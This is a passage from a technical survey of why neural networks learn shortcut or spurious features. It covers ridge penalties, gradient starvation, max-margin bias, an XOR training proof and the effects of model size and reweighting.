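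The theory wrongly predicts that the change is abrupt, because each of its candidate rules uses only its own features. The networks changed gradually and used a mixture of features near the crossover.

The way Marty and colleagues measured each feature's complexity also limits what the correlation can show. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the excess loss on new examples until the network had learned it. This method, called prequential coding, counts a feature as simple if a network learns it from few examples, so the prediction comes partly from the networks' learning curves. The theory adds an explanation of how features compete when they occur together, but its measure of simplicity still depends on the networks.

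Earlier work on language had already combined the same two ingredients. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten numbers. A target feature always determined the label, and the number 2 usually appeared with it. They then replaced a share of the 200,000 training examples with counter-examples in which the 2 appeared without the target. When the target was "the sequence contains a 1", which is about as easy to detect as a 2, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples were counter-examples. When the target was "the first and last numbers are equal", the network kept making errors even with a large share of counter-examples.

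Lovering and colleagues measured about 300 bits for the easy target and 398,000 bits for the hard one. Encoding 200,000 binary labels as fair coin flips takes only 200,000 bits, so on the compression account the hard rule could not shorten the encoding of that much data. They found the same relation in language models such as BERT and GPT-2, fine-tuned to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The easier the target feature was to extract from the pre-trained model, the fewer counter-examples the model needed. Marty and colleagues likewise suggest that pre-training reduces the number of bits needed to encode a robust rule, because the model has already learned part of it.

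*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) also attributes networks' preferences among equally predictive cues to the cues' complexity, which it defines as the length of the shortest program that fits the task.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) controls complexity more directly by using parities. A parity feature depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of bits is odd or even, and $AB$ is a parity of two bits. With 8,000 examples, a fully connected network reliably learned parities hidden in strings of up to 16 bits, and with 80,000 it learned them in strings of up to 22 bits. In another experiment, each input contained two parities. One was always eight bits long and agreed with the label 85% of the time, while the other varied in length and reliability. With 80,000 or more examples, networks used the more predictive feature in every case. This agrees with the lower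 crossover, but parities differ too much from photographs for the same numbers to apply to both.

### How a ridge penalty spreads weight to the cue

Description length is hard to calculate for most models, but a ridge penalty on linear regression has an exact solution. Suppose that a model receives $AB$ and $S$ from the core-copy example and minimises the average squared error plus $\lambda(w_{AB}^2 + w_S^2)$. With unlimited data, the weight on the cue is

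$$w_S = \frac{0.4\,\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2 - 0.64}$$

Without a penalty, the weight on $S$ is zero. Any penalty makes it positive, because $S$ can partly substitute for $AB$ on the source domain, and two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than a single large one.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weight on $AB$ | Weight on $S$ | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
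| 0.1 | 0.404 | 0.070 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.033 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the source error has hardly changed, but the model already uses the cue. The weight on $AB$ stays larger at every $\lambda$, so the predicted classes do not change and accuracy remains 75% in both domains.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse this effect for finite samples and many features. Each input consists of a core part $x$ and a spurious part $s$, with $d$ numbers in each. The label $y$ is a linear function of $x$ plus noise, so the core features are fully informative. They measure reliance on the spurious part by a covariance:

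$$\mathcal{C} = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x, s),\; y\big)$$

Here $s$ and $y$ come from the same example, and $\tilde x$ is the core part of an unrelated one. In their illustration, a truck is pasted onto the background of a boat picture. If the output still correlates with the label "boat", the correlation must come from the background. When predictions and noiseless labels have mean zero and variance one, the squared error on these recombined inputs is at least $2 - 2\sqrt{1-\mathcal{C}^2}$, which is 0.4 when $\mathcal{C} = 0.6$.

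If there is no penalty and the data determine a unique solution, $\mathcal{C}$ is zero on average over the label noise. The fitted weights are then the true weights, which are zero on $s$, plus an error that comes only from the noise. With a penalty and a sample size proportional to $d$, $\mathcal{C}$ is close to

$$\mathcal{C}(\lambda) \approx \theta^\top \Sigma\,(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1} P\, \Sigma\,\theta, \qquad 1 - \frac{\lambda}{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big((\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\big)$$

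where $\theta$ contains the true weights, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the input, and $P$ keeps only the spurious part. The number $\tau$ acts as the penalty after an adjustment for sample size. It is always larger than $\lambda$ and approaches it as data accumulate, so a small sample has a similar effect to a stronger penalty. With 2,000 examples and 800 input features, $\tau$ can be up to 1.67 times $\lambda$.

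The formula simplifies if each core feature has one spurious partner with correlation $\rho$, and all features have variance one and are otherwise uncorrelated:

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{\rho^2\,\tau}{(1+\tau)^2 - \rho^2}$$

This covariance rises from zero to a peak at $\tau = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ and then falls back towards zero. It falls because all the outputs shrink, but a heavily penalised model still uses the cue, and the cue's share of the outputs keeps growing. In the core-copy table, the weight on $S$ rises from 17% of the weight on $AB$ at $\lambda = 0.1$ to 77% at $\lambda = 10$.

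### Simple backgrounds and the choice of penalty

Bombari and Mondelli derive upper bounds on $\mathcal{C}$ that depend on two properties of the spurious features. The first is how much these features still vary once the core features are known. If this conditional variance is small, the object almost determines the background, and the bound allows heavy reliance on the background. The second is the largest eigenvalue of the spurious features' covariance matrix, which measures how much of their variation lies along a single direction. Bombari and Mondelli treat this eigenvalue as a measure of simplicity. It is large for a plain blue background, because the pixels change together from one picture to the next.

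A test of the second property used 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10. The central square of each image stood for the core part and the border for the spurious part. Adding random noise to the border made its variation less concentrated. As the theory predicts, $\mathcal{C}$ fell, and the error on source test images rose because the model had lost a helpful cue.

This makes the penalty hard to choose. With finite data and noisy labels, a small ridge penalty lowers the error on new source examples by keeping the weights from fitting noise. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, if the core features are uncorrelated with variance one and there are enough examples per feature, the penalty with the lowest source test loss lies in a range where $\mathcal{C}$ is positive and still rising. Tuning the penalty on held-out source data therefore selects a model that relies partly on the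 cue, even though the cue adds nothing once the core features are known.

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, show that the best ridge penalty for a target domain can be negative, which means enlarging the weights instead of shrinking them. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, also use ridge regression and find that there may be an optimal penalty or training time to avoid amplifying biases in the data. Neither result supports a general rule that more regularisation makes a model safer.

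### Wide models with a hidden penalty

Ridge regression without a penalty avoids the cue on average, but Bombari and Mondelli found that wide two-layer networks did not avoid it. On coloured digits and on the boat and truck pictures, the networks' $\mathcal{C}$ remained substantial even when $\lambda$ was close to zero.

They explain this with a random-features model, a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values while training adjusts only the second. If the number of neurons $p$ grows sufficiently faster than the number of examples $n$, and $n$ grows in proportion to $d$, the model's predictions approach those of linear ridge regression with the penalty

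$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda}{p}\right)$$

Here $\mu_1$ measures the linear part of the neurons' activation function and $\tilde\mu$ the nonlinear part. The term with $\tilde\mu$ is positive even if $\lambda = 0$, so the random features themselves act as a ridge penalty. With $d = 400$ and $n = 2{,}000$, this penalty is about 0.05 for tanh, a common activation function, and about 0.005 for a nearly linear activation. In simulations without an explicit penalty, $\mathcal{C}$ was clearly positive for tanh and close to zero for the nearly linear activation.

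The theorem also illustrates effective capacity. The random-features model is nonlinear and has more parameters than examples, but in this regime it predicts like a linear regression on the raw inputs. If the core feature were a product of two inputs, like $AB$, the model would miss it for the same reason a misspecified linear class would. Real networks also train their first layer, so they can avoid this limit. The theorem does not show how the number of parameters affects them.

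### More data and stronger regularisation

In both theories, a model can put weight on a cue that the Bayes predictor ignores. The theories differ on whether more data removes this reliance, mainly because they scale the penalty differently. In the compression account, the penalty on the model is fixed and the loss is a sum over examples, so the penalty per example falls as $1/N$. Bombari and Mondelli add a penalty with fixed $\lambda$ to the average loss. More data then lowers $\tau$ only as far as $\lambda$, and the core-copy model with $\lambda = 0.1$ keeps its weight of 0.070 on the cue however many examples it receives. If $\lambda$ shrank in proportion to $1/n$, this reliance would fade too. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) finds a similar trade-off between data and regularisation. Scarce data and a strong penalty suppress the weaker features, sometimes all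 of them, and more features emerge as data accumulate.

Stronger regularisation can move the compression learner towards the robust rule or away from it. If it multiplies the penalty on every model in the invented example by ten, the crossovers move to 60,000 and 3.8 million examples. With 50,000 examples, the learner then switches from the robust rule to the shortcut, but with a million it switches from the complex rule to the robust one. Ridge regression cannot produce this second, beneficial effect in Bombari and Mondelli's setting, because the core features there are fully informative and no complex cue could improve on them.

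The two theories also penalise different things. Ridge regression penalises large weights regardless of how hard a feature is to compute, so it treats $AB$ and $S$ alike once both are inputs. The compression account penalises computing the feature, but it fixes the penalty for each candidate rule in advance and assumes that the rules use separate features. The precise ridge results assume Gaussian inputs and a linear relation that the model class contains. Neither theory covers a deep network that learns several overlapping features from photographs.

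The ridge result may not apply directly to neural networks. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) examined methods that steer networks away from image regions marked as irrelevant. On the DecoyDERM data set, robustness to spurious features under four of these methods depended strongly on weight decay, a ridge-like penalty, and much less on how many images had marked regions. The paper therefore treats weight decay as one of the most critical settings for robustness on complex data, whereas in ridge regression a small penalty creates reliance on spurious features. But these networks were also trained with a second objective that discouraged use of the marked regions, so the experiment does not show how weight decay affects robustness under plain ERM.

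Both theories also assume that training reaches the minimum of its objective, but Paren's transformers often did not reach it. With 10,000 training steps on 18-bit parities, a transformer reached 76% test accuracy with 8,000 examples but only 50% with 80,000. Its accuracy on the larger training set was 51%, so it had not learned even the examples it was trained on. With 100,000 steps on the same 80,000 examples, it made no errors on training or test data.

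## Which features gradient descent learns first

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which starts from small random weights and repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small batch of examples at each step. Networks learn some features earlier than others. A shortcut learned early can slow or prevent the learning of a core feature, even if the model class contains an invariant predictor with an equal or lower loss.

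### The head start of a simple cue

In the core-copy example, the lowest-loss predictor is $0.5AB$, but gradient descent can take a long detour through the cue before reaching it. Suppose that the model is

$$f = u\,S + v_1 v_2\,AB$$

where the two factors $v_1$ and $v_2$ stand for the several weights that a network has to coordinate to compute a product. If they start at the same value $v$, they stay equal. Gradient descent on half the squared error, with very small steps, then follows

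$$\frac{du}{dt} = 0.4 - u - 0.8v^2, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = v\,(0.5 - v^2 - 0.8u)$$

The cue's weight $u$ starts growing at a rate of 0.4, while the factor $v$ grows in proportion to its own size, which is tiny at first. As $u$ approaches 0.4, the growth rate of $v$ also drops from 0.5 to 0.18, because the cue explains much of what $AB$ could explain. If $v$ starts at 0.01, the predictor at time 10 is about $0.396S + 0.007AB$, which is almost a pure shortcut. The weight on $AB$ reaches half its final value at about time 23, compared with 8.5 if the model had no cue. The cue's weight eventually returns to zero, so the shortcut is temporary here, but stopping training at time 10 gives a model with 30% accuracy in the target domain.

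Real networks also tend to learn simple statistics first. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on training dynamics, reviews the evidence. Refinetti and colleagues found in 2023 that networks trained with SGD first learn differences between the class averages, then the covariances, and only later more complex statistics. In the core-copy example, the average of $S$ differs between the classes but the averages of $A$ and $B$ do not, so the core feature appears only in the covariance of $A$ and $B$. Related work finds that networks learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. *Position* cautions that networks might instead be learning frequent patterns in the training data first, and that these happen to be simple.

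### Gradient starvation

With cross-entropy, fitting the cue also reduces the gradient available for learning anything else. Let the labels be $-1$ and $+1$, and let $m = y f(x)$ be the margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct and large when it is also confident. The loss and its gradient with respect to the weights $\theta$ are

$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad \nabla_\theta\,\ell = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\; y\,\nabla_\theta f(x)$$

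The fraction $1/(1+e^m)$ determines how strongly the example influences the next step.

| Margin $m$ | Weight of the example in the gradient |
|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.000045 |

Suppose that a cue is right on all 1,000 training examples and the network has used it to reach a margin of 5 on each. The examples' weights in the gradient then add up to 6.7, compared with 500 at the start of training, so the network learns about the core feature from these images about 75 times more slowly. If the cue is instead wrong on ten of the examples, those ten have a margin of $-5$ and a total weight of 9.9, which is more than the other 990 together. A few exceptions can therefore keep the gradient for the core feature from vanishing.

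*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in a model where one feature appears in every example of a class and another only in some. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, define it more generally, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength whose learning is slightly coupled. The proof covers cross-entropy with a ridge penalty and networks so wide that their output is approximately linear in their weights. Because the definition refers to the optimum of the penalised loss, longer training would not remove the effect in this setting.

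They illustrate the effect with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line separated the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap between the classes, and the network then used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training, common regularisers nor a different optimiser restored the curved boundary.

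Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the squared outputs. They tested it on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The experiment used a variant of the method with four settings to tune.

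On Colored MNIST, the remedy raised target accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. Using colour lowers the source loss, so starvation is not the only cause of failure there, and accuracy on the training data fell from 91% to 70%. The network still used colour. On test images that contained colour but no digit, it was right only 9.4% of the time, the same as the ERM network. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit could outweigh colour.

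Pezeshki and colleagues add that starvation can be useful when the strongest features remain reliable in the target domain, because ignoring the weaker ones protects the network from overfitting.

### Why large margins can favour the cue

When the training data are linearly separable, the logistic loss has no minimum at finite weights, because doubling the weights of a classifier that gets every example right always lowers the loss. Gradient descent on a linear classifier therefore makes the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

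The invariant classifier does not necessarily have the smallest weights. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) divide the training data into a majority where the cue is right and a minority where it is wrong. They found that, for MNIST and CIFAR-10, fitting more examples requires larger weights on the core features. Suppose that fitting every example with core features alone takes weights of norm 10, while fitting only the minority, without misclassifying the majority, takes norm 3.

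A classifier can give a weight of 1 to a cue with values $\pm 1$ and double the core weights that fit the minority. Each majority example then gets a margin of at least $0 + 1 = 1$, and each minority example at least $2 - 1 = 1$. The norm is $\sqrt{6^2 + 1^2} \approx 6.1$, well below 10, so the max-margin classifier uses the cue. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two core norms a geometric skew. They prove that the max-margin classifier puts substantial weight on the cue when this gap is large, and little weight on it when the gap is negligible.

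Their other explanation, statistical skew, concerns how slowly gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier. Consider two features with values $\pm 1$, a core feature that always equals the label and a cue that agrees with it for a fraction $p$ of the examples. The max-margin classifier gives the cue no weight. With the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which closely matches the logistic loss at large margins, gradient descent with tiny steps has an exact solution:

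$$w_c + w_s = \log(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_c - w_s = \log(1 + 2(1-p)t)$$

The cue's weight $w_s$ approaches $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.10 for $p = 0.9$, and never returns to zero. It shrinks relative to the core weight $w_c$ only because $w_c$ keeps growing, in proportion to $\log t$. At time 100, $w_s$ is 26% of $w_c$, and at time 1,000,000 it is still 8%. The classifier makes no errors as long as the cue stays at $\pm 1$, but at time 100 a misleading cue of size 4 would reverse the prediction.

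Both problems arise because a classifier can lower its loss by giving some examples larger margins than others. *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes training methods that favour uniform margins. In the two-feature example, majority examples have margin $w_c + w_s$ and minority examples have margin $w_c - w_s$, so equal margins require $w_s = 0$.

An output penalty such as the one in spectral decoupling can lead a classifier to use only the core features. For each example, the penalised loss $\log(1+e^{-m}) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}m^2$ is lowest at a single finite margin, about 1.63 for $\lambda = 0.1$. The classifier reaches that margin on every example by using the core features alone. This works only if the core features determine the label and the cue is sometimes wrong. If the cue is never wrong, a classifier that uses only the cue can reach the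 same margin on every example, so the two classifiers still have equal loss.

### A proof for an XOR core feature

Most of these results concern linear models or networks that behave like them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a nonlinear network with both layers trained together. Its data resemble the core-copy example without label noise. Each input has $d$ coordinates with values $\pm 1$. The label is $y = -x_1x_2$, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two coordinates. The third coordinate is a cue that disagrees with the label with probability $\lambda$, and the rest are random.

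The network has two layers with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs. It starts from small random weights of scale $\theta$ and trains on the logistic loss, with fresh examples at every step. Besides technical limits on its width, learning rate $\eta$ and batch size, the theorem assumes that exceptions to the shortcut become rare as the dimension grows, with $\lambda$ much smaller than $1/\log d$. Training then passes through three phases:

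| Phase | Number of steps, up to constants | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | $\sqrt{\log d / d}\;/\eta$ | Each neuron's weight on the cue takes the same sign as its output weight |
| Rapid growth | $\log\log d\;/\eta$ | The weights on the cue grow exponentially until predictions follow the cue |
| Suppression | $\big(\log d/\log\log d + \log(1/\theta)\big)/\eta$ | The cue's growth slows, and the XOR feature barely grows |

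At the end, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% where it is wrong. Glasgow (2024) had already proved that such a network can learn XOR in about $\log d/\eta$ steps when there is no cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that when the cue is present, the network still relies on it after a comparable number of steps.

The cue wins the early race because of its head start. Both features grow exponentially, but the constant push towards the XOR feature is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. Starvation then takes over. Let $\bar\gamma$ be the average margin that the cue provides on examples where it is right. The growth of the XOR feature contains a factor $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, so it becomes exponentially weaker as the network grows more confident in the cue. The cue itself stops growing when

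$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\gamma}} = 1 - \lambda, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \bar\gamma = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This margin is 2.2 if the cue is wrong 10% of the time and 6.9 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Rarer exceptions therefore lead to a larger margin and stronger suppression.

The theorem covers only a limited training period, so the network could still learn XOR later. In simulations with 100 coordinates, the XOR feature overtook the cue when exceptions were common enough, and several neurons learned XOR around step 500. The network still had a separate group of neurons for the cue.

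LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive when the XOR feature overtakes the cue in an idealised single neuron. With an initial XOR weight of 0.01, their formula gives about $13/\eta$ steps for $\lambda = 0.1$, $59/\eta$ for $\lambda = 0.01$ and $404/\eta$ for $\lambda = 0.001$. This supports the idea that the full network eventually learns the XOR feature, but they have no proof of that when $\lambda$ stays constant.

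XOR is also an unusually difficult core feature to learn, since neither of its inputs alone predicts the label. In photographs, parts of a cow's shape probably help predict the label on their own, so the delay could be much shorter.

### Predictivity and availability

Features that predict the label equally well can still differ in how easily a network learns them. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by joining pairs of images. One class combined a handwritten 0 from MNIST with a car from CIFAR-10, and the other a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either half of the image was enough to identify the class. Yunis (2026) reports in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that Shah and colleagues trained a variety of networks, all of which relied entirely on the digit. Using larger networks, regularisation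 or ensembles did not change this.

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeated the experiment. When the researchers randomised the digits in the test images, accuracy fell to 48%, roughly chance. When they randomised the vehicles, it stayed at 99.9%. A regulariser designed to favour simple functions made no difference, as they had expected, because the simple feature was the undesirable one.

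According to *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), Shah and colleagues also found that networks may rely on a simple feature even when a complex one predicts better. A feature is simple here if the network can use it to separate the classes with a simple boundary. The compression account in the previous section describes the same trade-off in terms of bits.

According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2024), which features a network uses depends on two properties, predictivity and availability. As *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) summarises them, predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the training labels, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

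In a linear model, the size of a feature can determine its availability. Suppose a core feature takes the values $\pm1$ and a cue takes the values $\pm3$, and both always have the same sign as the label. The smallest weights that give every example a margin of 1 are 0.1 on the core feature and 0.3 on the cue, so the cue contributes 0.9 of that margin. If the cue's sign reverses in the target domain, the margin becomes $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, and the classifier gets every example wrong even though the core feature still predicts the label perfectly.

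*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) addresses this bias in linear classifiers that use a network's features. Max-margin classifiers tend to rely most on the directions in which the features vary most, and whitening rescales the features to equalise the variance across directions. Whitening could not help in the example above because the two features always change together and so form a single direction.

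### Represented features and used features

A network may represent a core feature without using it. A network represents a feature if a simple classifier, called a probe, can recover the feature from the network's internal activations, and it uses the feature if changing the feature changes the output.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed a remedy based on this difference, called deep feature reweighting. They retrained only the last layer of a trained network, using data where the spurious correlation is absent, and found this sufficient for robustness. The method can work only if ordinary training has already produced usable core features.

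LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations suggest that the condition holds when exceptions are common enough. The network then contains separate neurons for XOR, and a new last layer can give them more weight. If exceptions are very rare, the XOR feature has hardly grown, so the new layer has little to use.

Yunis looked for vehicle features in a small network trained on the joined images. He examined the first layer's top singular vectors, which are the input patterns that the layer amplifies most. After ordinary training, the top two were digit detectors, with little signal from the vehicle half. He then trained a series of new networks, blocking each from using the main directions of its predecessors. Over successive rounds, finer curve detectors replaced the digit detectors, and the networks became more sensitive to the vehicles. Swapping cars and trucks in the test images hardly changed the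 predictions in early rounds but produced error rates above 70% in late rounds.

Yunis also trained a probe to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of five networks. The probe was right 65% of the time with networks from early rounds and 69% with networks from late rounds. He warns that both figures are probably too high because the probe was nearly as large as the original network. A classifier trained on the raw pixels would probably also beat the 50% chance level, so 65% is weak evidence that training had produced vehicle features.

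Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measure how much of the damage comes from lost core features. They compare a network trained on data with a shortcut to one trained on clean data, and test both on clean images. In a third network, the early layers learn from the shortcut data and the later layers from clean data. If $E$ is the error rate on clean images, then

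$$E_{\text{shortcut}} - E_{\text{clean}} = (E_{\text{shortcut}} - E_{\text{mixed}}) + (E_{\text{mixed}} - E_{\text{clean}})$$

For example, suppose the error rate is 30% with the shortcut data, 16% for the mixed network and 10% with clean data. Training the later layers on clean data then removes 14 of the 20 percentage points of error that the shortcut data added. Tsoy and Konstantinov call the remaining 6-point gap core feature forgetting, because the early layers no longer supply the necessary information.

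They applied this to four architectures and three kinds of shortcut: digit watermarks on CIFAR-10 images, backgrounds behind birds, and gender in CelebA. No single block of layers accounted for the whole effect. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deeper layers by forgetting the core features. The distribution of these contributions varied between data sets and architectures, so retraining only the last layer is unlikely to be enough in every case. The comparison with Kirichenko and colleagues is indirect, though, because Tsoy and Konstantinov trained the different parts in parallel instead of retraining the last layer of a trained network.

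### Effects of the learning rate

The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, also affects how much a network relies on a shortcut. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* trained most of its networks until they made no errors on the training data. Higher rates improved accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation. This held for parities, Colored MNIST, CelebA and a ten-class version of the joined images, and for several architectures. Higher rates also did as well as or better than changes to batch size, momentum, weight penalties and the loss function on robustness, compressibility and use of core features taken together. On ImageNet, networks trained at higher rates focused less on backgrounds.

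The paper's explanation is that large steps make the outputs grow quickly while the network still follows the cue, so its mistakes on the exceptions become very confident. If the cue is wrong on 10% of examples and the network follows it with equal confidence on all of them, the exceptions contribute 23% of the total gradient weight at margins of $\pm 1$, half at $\pm 2.2$ and 94% at $\pm 5$. The steps are then large and mostly oppose the shortcut. With a low learning rate, the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. Across data sets, test accuracy correlated strongly with the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training.

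The correlation fits this explanation but does not prove it, and the paper describes its account of the mechanism as far from complete. The XOR theorem does not prove it either, because it assumes a small learning rate. Within that range, the length of each phase is proportional to $1/\eta$, so a higher rate shortens the phases without changing their order. In practice, training diverges or accuracy drops sharply if the rate is too high.

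## Whether larger models rely less on shortcuts

Making a network larger can reduce or increase its reliance on shortcuts. A larger network can express more functions, which can remove its reliance on a cue that only made up for misspecification. But it can also memorise more training examples, so it can fit the exceptions to a shortcut without learning the core feature.

Comparisons between models often lump parameter count, depth, training data and pretraining together as "scale". *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) illustrates the problem with a different kind of error, the tendency of small language-model agents to repeat a tool call that has just failed. Within a model family, where the training data were roughly the same, the larger model had the weaker tendency. Across families, the strength of the tendency could differ by several nats (units of log-probability) between two models of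 similar size. A line fitted to all the models predicted that the tendency would vanish at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gave estimates from 20 to 79 billion.

### Reweighting and memorised exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied models with enough parameters to fit every training example. They gave extra weight to rare groups, where a group is a combination of label and spurious attribute. If $\hat p_g$ is the share of training examples in group $g$, the objective is

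$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\;\ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

so every group counts equally, however rare it is.

With unlimited data, reweighting changes which predictor has the lowest loss. In the label-copy example, giving examples with a wrong cue nine times the weight of the others makes $S$ independent of $Y$, and the minimiser becomes the invariant predictor $0.5AB$. Reweighting can also do harm. In the core-copy example, ERM already ignores the cue, but the reweighted minimiser is $0.44AB - 0.31S$, because making $S$ and $Y$ independent overall creates a negative correlation between them among inputs with the same value of $AB$.

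Sagawa and colleagues used the CelebA hair-colour task, where gender is the cue, and Waterbirds, which places pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds that usually match the bird. For CelebA they trained a ResNet10 network and increased its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they fitted logistic regressions to between 1 and 10,000 random features, computed from the output of a fixed, pretrained network.

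| Data set and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, widest networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit all examples | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Larger models had lower average test error on both data sets, so the damage to the worst group didn't show in the average. Without reweighting, error on the worst group was high at every model size. The experiment therefore shows that size can undo the benefit of reweighting, not that size makes plain ERM worse. The random-feature theory of Bombari and Mondelli concerns plain ERM, so it doesn't test this result.

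Gradient descent on separable data approaches the max-margin classifier, which is the same however the examples are weighted. A linear model large enough to fit every example therefore ends up with the same classifier under reweighting as under plain ERM.

To explain why this classifier uses the cue, Sagawa and colleagues analyse a linear model with one noisy core feature, one much cleaner cue and $N$ features of pure noise. When $N$ is large, the noise gives each training example a direction nearly at right angles to all the others. A classifier can memorise an example by putting weight on its direction, which hardly affects any other prediction but adds to the norm of the weights. Let $n_{\min}$ be the number of examples where the cue is wrong and $\sigma^2$ the typical squared length of a noise vector. Some classifier $w_{\text{cue}}$ that ignores the core feature, and every classifier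 $w_{\text{core}}$ that ignores the cue, then satisfy

$$\lVert w_{\text{cue}}\rVert^2 \le c_1 + c_2\,\frac{n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{core}}\rVert^2 \ge c_3\,\frac{n}{\sigma^2}$$

for positive constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. The smallest training set that their theorem covers has 100 exceptions among about 200,000 examples. If the noise in the core feature has variance 1, that feature has the wrong sign in 16% of examples. A classifier that relies on the cue then has to memorise about 100 examples, and one that relies on the core feature has to memorise about 32,000. The max-margin classifier has the smallest norm, so it favours the cue. This is close to the geometric skew of Nagarajan and colleagues, with the cost of memorising examples made explicit.

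The theorem states that, with enough noise features, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group. With no noise features and unlimited data, a reweighted model can keep that error below one quarter. The theorem assumes that the cue is almost free of noise and wrong in at most one example in 2,001. The cue is wrong far more often in both image data sets.

Simulations with milder imbalance showed the same pattern. With 3,000 examples and a cue that was wrong in 10% of them, the best worst-group error was 28.5%, from a small model, while large models levelled off at about 55%. After the researchers replaced the cue with noise, or made all the groups equally large, a large model did best. Larger models therefore did worse only when a clean cue and a large majority made the shortcut easy to use.

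This suggests discarding majority examples instead of reweighting the minority. On CelebA, cutting every group to the size of the smallest left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best reweighted network, a small one trained on all the data, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. With subsampling, larger models had lower worst-group and average errors. Stronger regularisation also lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models, but it raised their average error.

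### Fitting every example can rule out invariance

The max-margin classifier is only one of many that fit all the training data, so a different training method might find an invariant one. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some settings no such method exists. In their model, the label $y$ is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability and the input is

$$x = y\,\mu_c + y\,\theta\,\mu_s + \text{noise}$$

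where $\mu_c$ is the core direction, $\mu_s$ is a spurious direction at right angles to it, and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Only $\theta$ differs between domains. It is 1 in one source domain and $\theta_2$ in the other, and a target domain can have any value from $-1$ to 1. A linear classifier $w$ has the error rate

$$\epsilon_\theta(w) = Q\!\left(\frac{\langle w, \mu_c\rangle + \theta\,\langle w, \mu_s\rangle}{\sigma\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

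where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $t$. If the classifier responds to $\mu_s$ at least as strongly as to $\mu_c$, some value of $\theta$ makes the numerator zero, and the error there is 50%.

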